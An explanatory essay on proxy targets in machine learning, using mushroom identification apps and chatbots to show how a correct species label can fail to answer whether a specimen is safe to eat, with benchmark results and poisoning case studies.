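# Proxy targets: when a classifier's correct label does not answer the user's question

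## What a classifier answers and what its user asks

A classifier is a computer program that sorts its inputs into named categories. Examples include spam filters and phone apps that identify a mushroom's species from a photograph. Developers judge a classifier by how often its answers match the labels that people have already recorded. Users often have a different question, which a correct label may not answer.

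A forager photographs some porcini, an edible mushroom, and the app returns *Boletus edulis*, as any expert would. But the mushrooms have spent a warm afternoon in a plastic bag, and the people who eat them that evening fall ill. Moisture can collect on mushrooms in a plastic bag and spoil them, according to Penn State Extension's *preparing and preserving mushrooms*. Vidal's *Cèpes et bolets*, an article in a French medical reference, lists storage in plastic bags, along with age, worms and mould, as a cause of stomach and bowel symptoms. These symptoms usually start within four hours of the meal, according to *Edible mushrooms* by Tox Info Suisse, the Swiss poison centre.

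Swiss mushroom inspectors, who check what foragers bring home, have a separate category for illness after eating edible mushrooms. *Leitfaden für Pilzkontrollpersonen* (2026), the guide from their association, Vapko, classes these cases as food poisoning rather than mushroom poisoning in the strict sense. In practice, a case goes in this category only if an inspector had checked the mushrooms or a shop had sold them, because otherwise there is some doubt about which species the patient ate. The category therefore covers people who fell ill even though their mushrooms were, as far as anyone can tell, correctly identified. Porcini come first in the guide's list of species most often involved, but this doesn't show that they are riskier than other edible species, since the list consists of mushrooms that people eat a lot, and spoilage is only one of the causes the guide gives, along with oversized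 meals, short cooking and personal intolerance.

### How a classifier learns from labels

A training label is the answer that goes with an example. For a photograph of a mushroom, it is the species name that somebody gave it. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a machine from 1957, shows what a program does with such labels and is simple enough to follow all the way through. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe how it read an image through 400 photosensors, as a grid of 20 by 20 pixels, and sorted it into one of two classes. Write the pixel values as x₁ to x₄₀₀. The machine keeps a weight w for each pixel and computes the sum

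w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀.

The machine puts an image in class 1, here "porcini", if the sum is positive, and in class −1 otherwise. Each training photograph has a label y, which is either 1 or −1. The weights change only when the machine's output differs from the label. Each weight then shifts by y times its pixel value, which moves the sum towards the label's sign. The machine makes only a limited number of mistakes before it classifies every image correctly, provided that some setting of the weights can separate the two classes.

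Present-day identifiers have far more weights and categories than the pattern classifiers of the 1960s, but Hardt and Recht find current practice surprisingly close to that earlier work. In this kind of training, corrections still depend only on the picture and its label. If photographs of fresh porcini and of rotten porcini are both labelled "porcini", every correction pushes the model towards giving both the same answer. Labelling by species has this effect even if nobody decides to leave rot out.

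Developers measure accuracy by running the model on labelled examples it was not trained on and counting how many predictions match the labels. Accuracy is P(Ŷ = Y), the probability that the prediction Ŷ equals the label Y. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this the "label-matching" conception of accuracy. Tal notes that its main advantage is simplicity. Someone can score a skin-cancer model, for example, without knowing any dermatology. But because the count only compares predictions with labels, it cannot show whether the labels were the right ones to match.

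Suppose a test set holds 100 photographs of porcini, 15 of which show mushrooms too decayed to eat. A model that labels all 100 "porcini" has 100% accuracy, but a user who takes "porcini" to mean "safe to eat" will be wrong about 15 of them. Measuring that error requires a record of each mushroom's condition, which a dataset of species names doesn't include.

### Target, needed property and proxy

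The *target* is the variable that developers train a model to predict and score its answers against. In the app, it is the species. The *needed property* is what the user must know to decide, which for the forager is whether this specimen is safe for this person to eat. A *proxy target* is a target that stands in for the needed property, usually because it is easier to record. A *label* is the recorded value of the target for one example. *Ground truth* is the usual name for the labels that developers treat as correct in training and testing. The name can mislead, because a label can record the target perfectly and still not establish the needed property.

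In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y\* for the unobserved thing that decision-makers care about and Y for the proxy that a model predicts in its place. (They and Tal often call Y\* the "target variable", a term other writers use for what the model predicts.) Guerdan, Wu and colleagues split the building of a predictive tool into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose something on record as the proxy for Y\*. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict the proxy from the inputs. Test data can check only the prediction step, because nobody has recorded Y\* to compare the proxy with.

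They argue that every predictive tool for decisions contains a measurement step, though often nobody has written it down. When people eat what a mushroom app identifies, the unwritten assumption is that any specimen of an edible species is safe to eat, which the developer may never have believed. In an app for naturalists who want to know what is growing in a wood, species is both the target and the needed property, so there is no proxy. Species becomes a proxy when a forager uses the same app to plan dinner. Printing "edible" beside the name doesn't help, because *species-level edibility* is the same for every specimen of a species and so adds no information about whether a bag of mushrooms left in a warm car is safe to eat.

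*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) may help explain why a developer would choose species as the target. It reports interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they settle on a target when the concept they care about is vague. Textbook measurement starts by defining the concept, then designs a test for it and collects the data. The interviewees mostly started from data that already existed, and they swapped or combined candidate targets until one seemed good enough. Besides validity, they wanted a target that was simple, predictable from the inputs, portable to other settings and affordable. None of them built mushroom apps, so applying these criteria to species names is an inference, but species names meet most of them very well. Collections and field guides already contain the names, while spoilage has no comparable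 archive. A photograph often shows enough to predict the species, and the name stays the same whether or not anyone eats the mushroom.

The species name does worse on validity. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. It differs from reliability, which is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result. An app that returns "porcini" for the same mushroom from every angle and in any light is reliable, but the mushroom may still be rotten. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) points out that scientists have long insisted on distinguishing an instrument that measures something well defined from one whose outputs are merely repeatable.

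A measure's validity is hard to check when the concept it stands for is not recorded. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl proposed an indirect method, which *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) summarises. Theory implies what a good measure should correlate with, what it should be distinct from, and how stable it should be across settings, and a measure becomes more trustworthy as more of these expectations hold. The same method can be applied to species as a measure of whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Species separates deadly mushrooms from edible ones, as a measure of safety should, but it does not change when an edible mushroom spoils. A target's validity therefore depends on the decision it is used for. Species has a fair claim to validity for telling porcini from death caps, but almost none for telling fresh porcini from week-old ones.

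### Three gaps between the question and the answer

A wrong or useless answer can arise at three places, and people tend to run them together under the word "inaccurate".

One gap is between what the user needs to know and what the classifier is trained to predict. The forager needs to know whether a find is safe to eat, but the developers chose species as the target. That choice creates the gap before anyone takes a photograph.

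The recorded label can also differ from the target. Suppose an expert sorting training photographs files a summer porcini (*Boletus aestivalis*) under *Boletus edulis*. The target was the true species, so the label is wrong. Tal distinguishes this sort of "label bias", along with plain recording errors, from "target specification bias", a mismatch between what the labels are intended to record and what decision-makers want to know. Label errors also vary in how much harm they can cause. Both species are true porcini that people like to eat, so this mistake makes the dataset less accurate but doesn't matter to someone who wants to eat the mushroom. Confusing a porcini with a poisonous bolete would be the same type of error, but it could lead someone to eat a poisonous mushroom.

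The last gap is between the recorded label and what the model learned. Imagine that most of the porcini photographs in a training set show the mushrooms in a wicker basket, while most photographs of other species show them in the ground. A model could reach high accuracy on test photographs from the same collection by detecting wicker, but it would fail on porcini photographed in the grass. This can happen even when every label is correct and species is what the user wants to know.

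These problems have different remedies. A second expert can catch the misfiled photograph. Adding photographs of porcini in grass and other mushrooms in baskets to both the training and test sets will show that the classifier has been detecting wicker, and will probably correct it. Neither remedy helps a user who needs to know whether a mushroom is rotten. The problem of proxy targets is the gap between the property the user needs to know and the target the classifier predicts, and it remains even when the other two problems are completely fixed.

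### Why more data and higher accuracy leave the gap in place

A little arithmetic shows how the errors combine. Let Y be 1 if the species is edible, let Y\* be 1 if this specimen is safe for this person, and let Ŷ be the model's answer. Whenever the model agrees with Y, it is wrong about safety exactly when Y is wrong about safety. The rate at which the model misleads the forager can therefore differ from the rate at which the species itself misleads the forager by no more than the model's own error rate:

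P(Y ≠ Y\*) − P(Ŷ ≠ Y) ≤ P(Ŷ ≠ Y\*) ≤ P(Y ≠ Y\*) + P(Ŷ ≠ Y).

More photographs with correct species names can reduce P(Ŷ ≠ Y) but not P(Y ≠ Y\*), which does not depend on the model. In the invented test set, 15 porcini in 100 are unfit to eat, so even a model that names every species correctly misleads the forager on 15% of the photographs. A model that errs on 5% of the photographs misleads the forager on between 10% and 20% of them.

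The lower end of that range deserves a second look. The forager does best, at 10%, when all five of the model's errors fall on rotten specimens, which it takes for some inedible species. Each of these counts as a mistake in the accuracy score and saves somebody a bad night. If the developers now fix the five mistakes, accuracy rises from 95% to 100%, and the forager's error rate rises with it, from 10% to 15%. Whether real identifiers err in this convenient way is a separate matter. The arithmetic only rules out the assumption that a gain in accuracy must be a gain for the user. (Deliberate pressure on a proxy brings further trouble of its own.)

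Chouldechova and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a thought experiment, the "Oracle Test", which Guerdan and colleagues recommend in *Ground(less) Truth*. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider which worries remain. For the porcini, these are the bag, the heat, the hours since picking, the cooking, and who will eat them. The chance of harm that remains when a model predicts every label correctly is the *residual risk*, which no leaderboard of species identifiers measures.

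Tal reserves the term "proxy bias" for cases in which the label and the wanted variable are different kinds of property, as when the cost of a patient's care stands in for the severity of the illness, and thinks better labels can fix it. Using species as a stand-in for safety looks like such a case. Human advisers already make the missing judgement about safety. DGfM's *Positivliste der Speisepilze* (2026), the German Mycological Society's list of edible species, is an aid for beginners in mushroom advice, and according to its preface the adviser will also consider the quality and age of what the forager has brought. Someone could record the adviser's verdict on each specimen and train a model on those verdicts.

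Such a dataset would narrow the gap a good deal. But it would still record an adviser's opinion of the mushroom, while the forager wants to know what would happen after eating it, which is harder to record. Tal's main argument is that decision-makers usually want to know about situations that have not occurred, while labels can only come from ones that have. A register of mushroom meals would contain outcomes only for the mushrooms that somebody ate. It would have no entries for the slimy ones that people threw away, so a model trained on it would learn least about those.

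## How species identifiers work and how often the name is right

*FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for training and testing species identifiers, built from mushroom photographs in the Atlas of Danish Fungi. It contains about 350,000 observations collected over twenty years, with some 630,000 photographs. Experts labelled the observations by species, and DNA sequencing supports the names in a separate test set of 2,041 observations, so the labels are about as reliable as species names for fungi get.

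### From a photograph to the word "edible"

In their main tests, Picek and colleagues shrank each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. A neural network turns the pixels into one score, z, for each of the n species it knows. A standard function called softmax then turns the scores into numbers that behave like probabilities. For species 1 it is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

The numbers for all the species add up to one, so when training raises the number for the species on the label, it lowers the others.

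The network divides all its probability among the species it knows, so a mushroom of any other species still gets a name from the list unless the developers add a way to decline. The lists can be short. According to *Automatic Fungi Recognition*, in October 2021 one app with over a million downloads recognised 210 species and another recognised 900. Claypool notes in *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation* that more than 5,000 species of fleshy mushroom grow in North America alone. Picek and colleagues tried several methods for telling familiar species from unfamiliar ones, and none worked well. When each method was set to get 95% of one group right, the best got only 36.9% of the other right.

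The best network in their main comparison ranked the correct name first for 70.2% of test photographs of species it was trained on, and in the top three for 83.2%. For about 13% of the photographs, then, the correct name was second or third, so a user shown only one name would not see it. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, in the Australian newspaper the Sentinel-Times, reports that apps tend to show only one name and leave out how uncertain it is.

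The 70.2% also overstates how well the network identifies rare species, because most of the photographs are of common mushrooms. Picek and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score, which combines how many of a species' photographs the network finds with how often it is right when it uses that name. The average score was 39.8% when every species counted equally. In a separate test on species with fewer than five training observations, the best method got 21.8% of the names right.

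The final step involves no image recognition. An app of this kind takes the winning name, finds it in a table of species and prints the entry beside it, "edible" or "poisonous". Doing things in this order can discard a warning that was already in the network's output. Take an invented case in which the network gives 0.40 to the miller, an edible white mushroom, 0.35 to the deadly fool's funnel and 0.20 to the poisonous silky pinkgill. The miller wins and the screen reads "edible". But a developer could have looked up every species on the list and added the probabilities:

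P(poisonous) = t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + … + tₙpₙ,

where t is 1 for a species the table lists as poisonous and 0 for any other. Here the sum is at least 0.55, so the network rated a poisonous species more likely than not. (A developer who thinks a missed poisonous mushroom much worse than a wasted edible one would print a warning at far lower values than that.)

### Where the entry "poisonous" comes from

FungiTastic gives each observation a "toxicity status", a single yes-or-no value for the species. Picek and colleagues explain that they label non-edible species as poisonous too, because those can also cause serious health problems. A fungus that is too tough to chew can therefore get the same value as a death cap.

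This errs on the safe side for a forager, but a doctor whose patient has already eaten the specimen would want to distinguish the two. Some species fit neither value. Quartz, reporting on a study by the American consumer group Public Citizen, lists 40 North American species that are poisonous raw but safe after cooking, 75 that are deadly or toxic however people prepare them, and 36 that are under suspicion.

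Authorities also disagree about whether some species are edible. Quesma, a software company that tested chatbots on FungiTastic photographs in 2026, chose its species from Poland's official list of mushrooms that people may sell and Wikipedia's list of deadly ones. The yellow knight (*Tricholoma equestre*) was on both. Some countries consider it edible, though it has killed people. Whoever fills in the table has to pick one answer, and the user doesn't see that it is disputed.

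The practice of grouping doubtful species with poisonous ones predates photo recognition. The UCI Mushroom dataset, a standard exercise in machine-learning courses since 1987, contains 8,124 hypothetical specimens that its makers generated from a field guide's descriptions of 23 species. Each row lists features such as odour and gill colour, followed by the label "edible" or "poisonous", and species of unknown edibility were labelled poisonous. According to the review *Phenotypic Analysis of Edible Mushroom Fruiting Bodies in Monocular RGB Images*, early research on telling edible from poisonous mushrooms mostly used tables of features like this, and photographs came later.

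A classifier trained on the UCI rows still has the proxy problem, even though it predicts edibility and never mentions species. The dataset's creators copied each edibility label from the field guide's entry for the species, so the label records whether the species is edible. No row describes a mushroom that somebody picked, so none describes one that had spoiled.

### How often apps get the name right

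The most recent comparison of apps appeared in the journal *npj Science of Food* in 2026. The Sentinel-Times reports that researchers tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of close to 60 species. The best tool failed on almost one photograph in seven, and the worst on more than nine in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. iDNES.cz's *Aplikace na houby v telefonu se v testech umí splést*, a Czech news report, adds that the tools had more trouble with young or atypical mushrooms and with partly hidden ones, which are common in woods.

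The best tool's score of about 85% can't be compared with the 70.2% of the network trained on FungiTastic, because the first test used about 60 species and the second used thousands. The spread between tools is more useful to a forager, because someone browsing an app store can't tell whether they are downloading one of the more accurate tools or one of the less accurate ones. An overall failure rate also counts every wrong name equally, whether the app mistook one harmless milkcap for another or a death cap for a field mushroom.

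An older Australian study looked at poisonous species separately. Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, tested Picture Mushroom, Mushroom Identificator and iNaturalist on photographs of 78 specimens that people had sent to the poisons centre and the botanic gardens in Victoria in 2020 and 2021. A mycologist confirmed each specimen's name, and three researchers independently ran every app. Picture Mushroom did best. iDNES.cz reports that it correctly identified 49% of all specimens and 44% of the poisonous ones. The other apps scored lower on poisonous species, as low as 30%, according to the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology. Picture Mushroom misidentified the death cap twice, and iNaturalist did so once.

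These figures are dated, since developers have had five years to retrain their models. With only 78 specimens, chance could also move the 49% by about eleven points either way. Mushrooms sent to a poisons centre are an unusual sample because they probably include more of the kinds that frighten people, but that makes them reasonable for testing whether an app protects its users. Hodgson and colleagues began the study because they had seen more poisonings after apps identified poisonous species as edible.

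Identification is difficult partly because a photograph carries less information than a mushroom in the hand. An experienced picker also considers smell, texture, the time of year and what the mushroom is growing on. An app could ask for some of this, though it would have to rely on the user to describe the smell. When Picek and colleagues gave a network the habitat, month and growing surface as well as the picture, its accuracy on a smaller set of species rose by 3.6 percentage points.

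Plant apps have done somewhat better on ordinary species. In a Canadian comparison, *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, Flora Incognita named 79.2% of plants correctly and iNaturalist 66.5%, both below the range for experts. The apps have done poorly on toxic plants, at least in older versions. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* cites a test on 17 toxic plants in which PlantSnap identified one and Pl@ntNet eight.

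### Chatbots on the same task

People now also send photographs to general-purpose chatbots, and they don't always ask for a species name. *NoteVQA* (2026), a benchmark built from questions posted in online communities, includes one from somebody with a full basket of mushrooms: "Eager to know which are edible and which are poisonous." Although the user asked about eating them, the model's written plan starts with an image search to identify the species, followed by a search for identification methods and then safety warnings.

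Quesma measured how well chatbots do that step. It took 1,040 FungiTastic photographs of 55 species, about 20 of each, and asked each model for the five most likely Latin names. It then sorted the mistakes by whether the named species was edible. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with about 64% of first guesses correct, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got about 53%. The two leading Gemini models still gave around 12% of the poisonous mushrooms the name of an edible species. Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller open model, did so for over a third. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had a low rate of dangerous errors, but only because it so often gave no guess.

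The results for individual species are more informative than the averages. This table shows some of them as percentages of all answers. The rows add up to less than 100 because some answers fit none of the columns.

| Species | Correct name | Wrong name, edible species | Wrong name, inedible species | Wrong name, poisonous species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap (deadly) | 46 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
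| Funeral bell (deadly) | 39 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| Fool's funnel (deadly) | 30 | 49 | 4 | 10 |
| Splendid webcap (deadly) | 16 | 27 | 15 | 26 |
| Fatal dapperling (deadly) | 5 | 32 | 14 | 35 |
| False saffron milkcap (edible) | 29 | 48 | 10 | 3 |
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9 | 73 | 7 | 3 |

The models named the hornbeam bolete correctly in 9% of answers and the poisonous fool's funnel in 30%. The hornbeam bolete mistakes hardly matter to a cook, because most of the wrong names belong to other edible boletes. The fool's funnel mistakes are more dangerous, because nearly half of all answers were the names of edible mushrooms. A wrong name can still keep someone from eating a poisonous mushroom. The models named the death cap correctly in only 46% of answers, but in another 26% they named a different species that nobody should eat.

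Quesma published the test on its company blog, without peer review. Even an expert sometimes can't identify a species from a single photograph. The models may also have seen some of the photographs during training, since they came from a public atlas, and Picek and colleagues warn that the training data of large models may cover nearly the whole internet. If anything, that would make the scores too high.

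Quesma also chose species that people are likely to come across in a forest. Results on rare species have been far worse. *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification* (2025) describes an entry to a contest on species with very few training photographs. The best Gemini model the team tried scored around 13%, but they chose from the cheaper models of the time, so newer ones may do better.

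Editors at the Polish website Android.com.pl showed six photographs of forest mushrooms to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity and asked what each mushroom was and whether it was edible, according to Centrum.cz's *Chatbot říká, že je houba jedlá*. All four agreed on only one, a young parasol mushroom. For a violet mushroom in moss, ChatGPT named the wood blewit and the others named the amethyst deceiver. Both species are edible, so the chatbots gave the same advice despite disagreeing about the name. For orange mushrooms on a stump, the answers ranged from a poisonous species to one that is merely inedible. Six photographs are far too few to rank the chatbots. But the editors also noticed that Grok sounded the most convincing and gave the fewest cautions, which a test that only counts correct names would not measure.

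### What apps promise and what doctors advise

Some developers advertise a safety judgment rather than a species name. The listing for *Mushroom Identifier & Forage* in Apple's App Store includes the line "Instantly identify if it's safe to eat with AI". The developer of *Mushroom Identifier*, another app there, claims 95.07% accuracy on more than 5,000 species. But that app's listing also has instructions to upload a photo of "an insect" and advertises a database of insect images, so it is unclear which product the figure describes.

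Some users treat these apps as safety checks. One App Store reviewer of Picture Mushroom describes scanning some mushrooms within reach of the family dog and being glad to learn that they were very poisonous. Like most people who rate an app, the reviewer had no way of knowing whether the answer was right. In October 2021, while Hodgson and colleagues were still collecting specimens, Picture Mushroom had 4.2 stars out of 5.

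An app's disclaimer can contradict its purpose. According to Mental Floss, the developer of one mushroom app rewrote its description after a public outcry. The new description presented the app as a guide for people who hunt and sell truffles, said it was not for foraging for food, and strongly advised against handling or eating any wild mushrooms. Such a notice may help the developer in court, but a forager who follows it cannot use the app to choose mushrooms to eat.

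*Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a clinical review, reports that the French food safety agency, ANSES, advises people not to eat mushrooms that only an app has identified. According to the review, apps are acceptable for education but not for deciding whether a mushroom is edible or for ruling out poisoning, because false reassurance can lead people to eat something they would otherwise have left alone or to put off seeing a doctor.

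Apps still identify mushrooms better than most of their users do. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, a study of German laypeople, participants correctly named an average of two out of twelve local fungi and judged edibility correctly for 36%. The best app of 2021 named a larger share correctly. But people who can't name a mushroom have a good reason to leave it in the ground, and an app that is wrong half the time removes that reason by giving them a name.

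It is hard to establish how often this ends in hospital. ČT24's *Aplikace označila jedovatou muchomůrku za jedlou* describes a patient treated at IKEM, a Prague hospital, after eating a death cap that an app had recommended as edible. The same report gives a 67% rise in mushroom calls to the Czech poison centre over one September and October, from 326 to 546. The centre noted that foragers had started asking AI for advice, but the rise is weak evidence against apps because more people may have gone picking that year, and 479 of the 546 cases were minor.

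Global Times' *Boy almost dies after family eats poisonous mushrooms* describes a family in China who picked mushrooms that resembled *Termitomyces*, a popular edible kind, and checked them with an app, which returned "non-toxic". All three fell ill, and the nine-year-old son developed acute liver failure before recovering in hospital. The app's network may have misidentified the species, or its toxicity table may have had the wrong entry for the correct species. The family saw only the verdict, so they had no name to check in a field guide or with someone who knew mushrooms.

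## What a correct species name leaves out

Even if an app named every mushroom correctly, some users would still fall ill after eating edible species. Poison centres and hospitals see such patients every autumn, and several have tried to count them.

### How often edible species make people ill

The highest count comes from Poland, where Gawlikowski, Romek and Satora (2015) interviewed patients with mushroom poisoning and examined spores under a microscope to identify what they had eaten. Edible species accounted for 400 of the 457 cases, according to Nieminen and Mustonen's *Toxic Potential of Traditionally Consumed Mushroom Species* (2020), a review of illness after eating traditional edible kinds. The most frequent were honey fungus, parasols, slippery jacks, chanterelles and field mushrooms, all of which guidebooks recommend. Nieminen and Mustonen think most of these illnesses were probably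 not directly connected to a poison in the species.

Other counts are lower. The overview *Zatrucia grzybami jadalnymi* (Gawlikowski, Bilska-Kos and Satora, 2018) gives a range of 25% to 87%, the top of which is presumably the 2015 result. A range that wide suggests that the studies differ in more than the local mushrooms. They also vary a great deal in how often anybody finds out what the patient ate.

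Keller, Klukowska-Rötzler and colleagues (2018), in *Mushroom Poisoning*, found 51 cases in seventeen years of emergency records at Bern's university hospital. They concluded that most involved edible species, probably after bad handling. The evidence for this is limited. Nobody identified the mushroom in 22 cases, so "most" can only describe the other 29, and up to ten of those patients had eaten something poisonous. The researchers also didn't collect data on how patients had carried or stored their mushrooms, and took the handling explanation from earlier research.

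La Rosa, Corrias and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiology and clinical aspect of mushroom poisonings in South Sardinia*, had much better identifications to work with because hospitals there can call on official mushroom inspectors. The inspectors identified the mushrooms in 162 of 164 cases between 2011 and 2021. There were 81 identifications of toxic species, 60 of edible ones and 45 of "not edible" ones. The total exceeds the number of cases, perhaps because some patients had eaten several species in one meal. Edible species made up about a third of the total. The Polish figure of 400 out of 457 could still be right, since Poles and Sardinians pick different mushrooms, but it can't be assumed to hold everywhere.

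The Milan poison centre has come closest to observing residual risk directly. *Epidemiology and clinical aspects of edible mushroom-related paediatric poisonings in Italy* (Assisi, Cordoni and colleagues, 2025) covers only people who fell ill after eating mushrooms that a mycologist had found edible, before or after the meal. The centre received 1,203 requests for advice about such cases from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 79 concerned children aged twelve or under, most of whom were observed in hospital for six hours to a day. The centre's files usually lack the species, and nobody recorded whether the mushrooms were raw or cooked. The files also can't be used to calculate a rate of illness, because people who ate checked mushrooms and felt fine had no reason to call.

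That missing denominator affects all of these studies. Suppose people eat 990 meals of edible mushrooms and 10 of poisonous ones, and 1% of the edible meals and half of the poisonous ones make somebody ill. Edible species then account for about ten illnesses and poisonous species for five, so two-thirds of the cases come from edible species, although a poisonous meal is fifty times as likely to cause one.

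Severity also varies widely. About 80% of the Bern patients went home within 24 hours and none died. The three with confirmed death cap poisoning stayed five to 33 days, and one of them developed kidney failure and paralysis on one side. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 people in northern California fell ill in the winter of 2025–2026 after eating death caps or related species. Three needed liver transplants and four died. Amatoxins, the liver poisons in these mushrooms, cause more than 90% of mushroom deaths worldwide. For comparison, Gizmodo's *Relying on AI to Identify Mushrooms Could Kill You* counts at least 133,000 reported mushroom poisonings from 1999 to 2016, of which 704 caused major harm and 52 caused death.

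This may explain why experts seem to disagree about the main cause of mushroom poisoning. The review *Recent Advances in Toxic Wild Mushroom Distribution and Social Epidemiology* attributes it to amateurs who mistake toxic species for edible ones. ANSES's *Poisonings due to wild mushroom consumption* lists such confusion alongside eating edible mushrooms that are in poor condition, undercooked or badly stored. The main cause depends on whether one counts stomach upsets, which involve many edible species, or deaths, which mostly involve death caps. Species is therefore the most important property for a foraging app to identify if the aim is to prevent deaths, but a correct species name will not prevent many of the stomach upsets or, as some of the cases below show, a few of the deaths.

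### Spoilage

Mushrooms are about 90% water, and bacteria grow on them quickly in a warm, damp bag. As the bacteria break down protein, they convert amino acids into compounds called amines, including cadaverine and putrescine. Assisi and colleagues attribute some illness after eating edible mushrooms to these amines, which they blame on plastic bags and poor storage.

According to the North American Mycological Association's *2006 2017 Summary of Mushroom Poisoning Reports* (2023), the symptoms of bacterial and mould contamination are extremely similar to those of most mushroom poisonings, so doctors can't easily tell them apart. Some patients in its reports had eaten old mushrooms, or ones that had been frozen raw, which it says lets bacteria keep growing. Freezing mostly halts bacteria without killing them, so the growth presumably happens before the mushrooms freeze through and after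 they thaw. If a patient is vomiting and the mushroom is identified as a porcini, the patient may have eaten a rotten specimen, an undercooked one or too much, and the species name doesn't help the doctor work out which.

Tuna and mackerel flesh is rich in the amino acid histidine. If the fish gets warm after it dies, bacteria can convert the histidine into histamine, the substance that the human body releases in an allergic reaction. People who eat enough of it flush, sweat and get headaches or diarrhoea, often within an hour. Cooking kills the bacteria but doesn't remove the histamine. Because the fish may look and smell normal, a photograph of a tuna steak could be enough to identify the species but contain no usable information about the hazard. The species name still has some value, because it identifies a fish that must stay cold from the boat to the kitchen.

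Contamination can also occur without visible decay. Enoki are small white mushrooms that growers cultivate indoors, so there is little doubt about which species is in the packet. But Nieminen and Mustonen cite an American outbreak in which enoki carried *Listeria*, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator, and four people died. The outbreak is an exception to the rule that edible species cause only mild illness. Thorough cooking would have killed the bacteria, but people often eat enoki raw or barely warmed.

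### Infestation

Small flies lay eggs on wild mushrooms, and the larvae tunnel up through the stem into the cap. A porcini full of larvae can look flawless from above. The main objection to the larvae themselves is disgust, but their tunnels let bacteria in and the mushroom decays faster. Pickers check for larvae by cutting the stem lengthwise, but a user photographing a mushroom in the grass hasn't done that yet.

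Regulators allow some insects in food because farmers and canneries couldn't keep them all out. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes the levels of natural defects at which it will act against a product. For canned mushrooms, one such level is an average of 20 maggots per 100 grams of drained mushrooms. A classifier for infestation would therefore need more than the labels "clean" and "wormy". Someone would have to decide how many larvae are too many, and a cook might choose a different number than a cannery inspector would.

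Larvae of the roundworm *Anisakis* live in herring, cod, salmon and many other sea fish. If a person swallows them alive, they can burrow into the wall of the stomach or bowel and cause severe pain. Cooking kills them, and so does freezing at a low enough temperature for long enough. Food regulators in Europe and the United States therefore require or recommend freezing many kinds of fish that people will eat raw. Two fillets of the same wild salmon can look alike even though only one has been frozen, so the user needs a storage record, which better image recognition would not supply.

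### Life stage

Ackee is Jamaica's national fruit. Cooks use the pale flesh around the seeds, but only from ripe fruit, because unripe flesh contains large amounts of the toxin hypoglycin A. The body converts it into a compound that blocks the breakdown of fatty acids, and the liver can no longer make enough new glucose. Blood sugar falls, and vomiting can progress to seizures, coma and death. As the fruit ripens, the toxin level in the flesh drops steeply and the pod splits open on the tree. The seeds remain poisonous.

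A closed ackee and an open one are the same species, but the closed one is unripe and can kill someone who eats it. The difference is easy to see while the fruit is on the tree, and a model could learn it from ordinary photographs labelled by ripeness. Once a cook has removed the flesh from the pod, most of that visual evidence is gone, which is one reason the Food and Drug Administration admits canned ackee only from producers it has cleared.

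Pokeweed, a tall North American plant with purple berries, goes the other way. In the southern United States people traditionally pick the young shoots in spring and boil them in several changes of water. The plant becomes more toxic as it matures, and its root is dangerous at any age. A plant app that returns *Phytolacca americana* for a spring shoot and for a two-metre plant in August is right both times, but a cook who relied on the name alone would have no reason to treat them differently. (Many poison centres would prefer that nobody ate it at any stage.)

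Some mushrooms change within hours. The gills of inky caps digest themselves into a black liquid to release the spores. The shaggy ink cap is good to eat while it is young and white, and cooks try to use it the day they pick it. Sevindik, Korkmaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN Architectures, Fusion Strategies, and Explainable AI*, trained networks to tell apart seven species of this group from 1,692 photographs. They deliberately kept photographs of mushrooms at different stages of maturity so that the models would cope with conditions in the field. Their best model named 89.35% of test photographs correctly. This was clearly the right way to build a dataset for naming species, but it gives a firm white cap and a dripping black one the same label, just as fresh and rotten porcini get the same label.

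Life stage can also cause an ordinary naming error. A very young death cap is enclosed in a white membrane and looks like a small egg. Foragers sometimes mistake these eggs for puffballs, round white mushrooms that are edible when young. Cutting one from top to bottom shows the difference, because a young puffball is solid white inside, while an *Amanita* shows the outline of a cap, gills and stem. The correct species name would be enough to keep the forager safe here, but the outside of the mushroom doesn't show enough to identify it.

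### Preparation

In March and April 2023, 51 people fell ill after eating at a restaurant in Montana, and two of them died. In *Outbreak Linked to Morel Mushroom Exposure*, Demorest, Hinnenkamp and colleagues (2024) investigated with a case-control study, comparing what sick and healthy people ate. The likely source was morels, a prized edible mushroom. Raw morels were more strongly linked to illness than cooked or partly cooked ones.

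*Foodborne illness outbreaks attributed to chemical hazards in the United States, 2011–2025* reports that DNA analysis identified the supplier's mushrooms as true morels, *Morchella sextelata*, rather than poisonous false morels, which look somewhat similar. Laboratory tests for bacterial toxins, heavy metals, pesticides and common poisons were all negative. Other customers had received mushrooms from the same lot, cooked them thoroughly and reported no ill effects.

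The two kitchens offer a close comparison because they used the same species from the same lot but prepared it differently. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, since it relies on an absence of complaints from the other customers and not on a follow-up of everyone who ate there. Researchers also know little about how morels harm people. Cooking may not remove all the risk, as *Warning on False or True Morels and Button Mushrooms* discusses poisonings from cooked and dried true morels as well as raw ones. But a perfectly accurate photo app would have labelled the mushrooms on those plates an edible species, and so would the DNA test.

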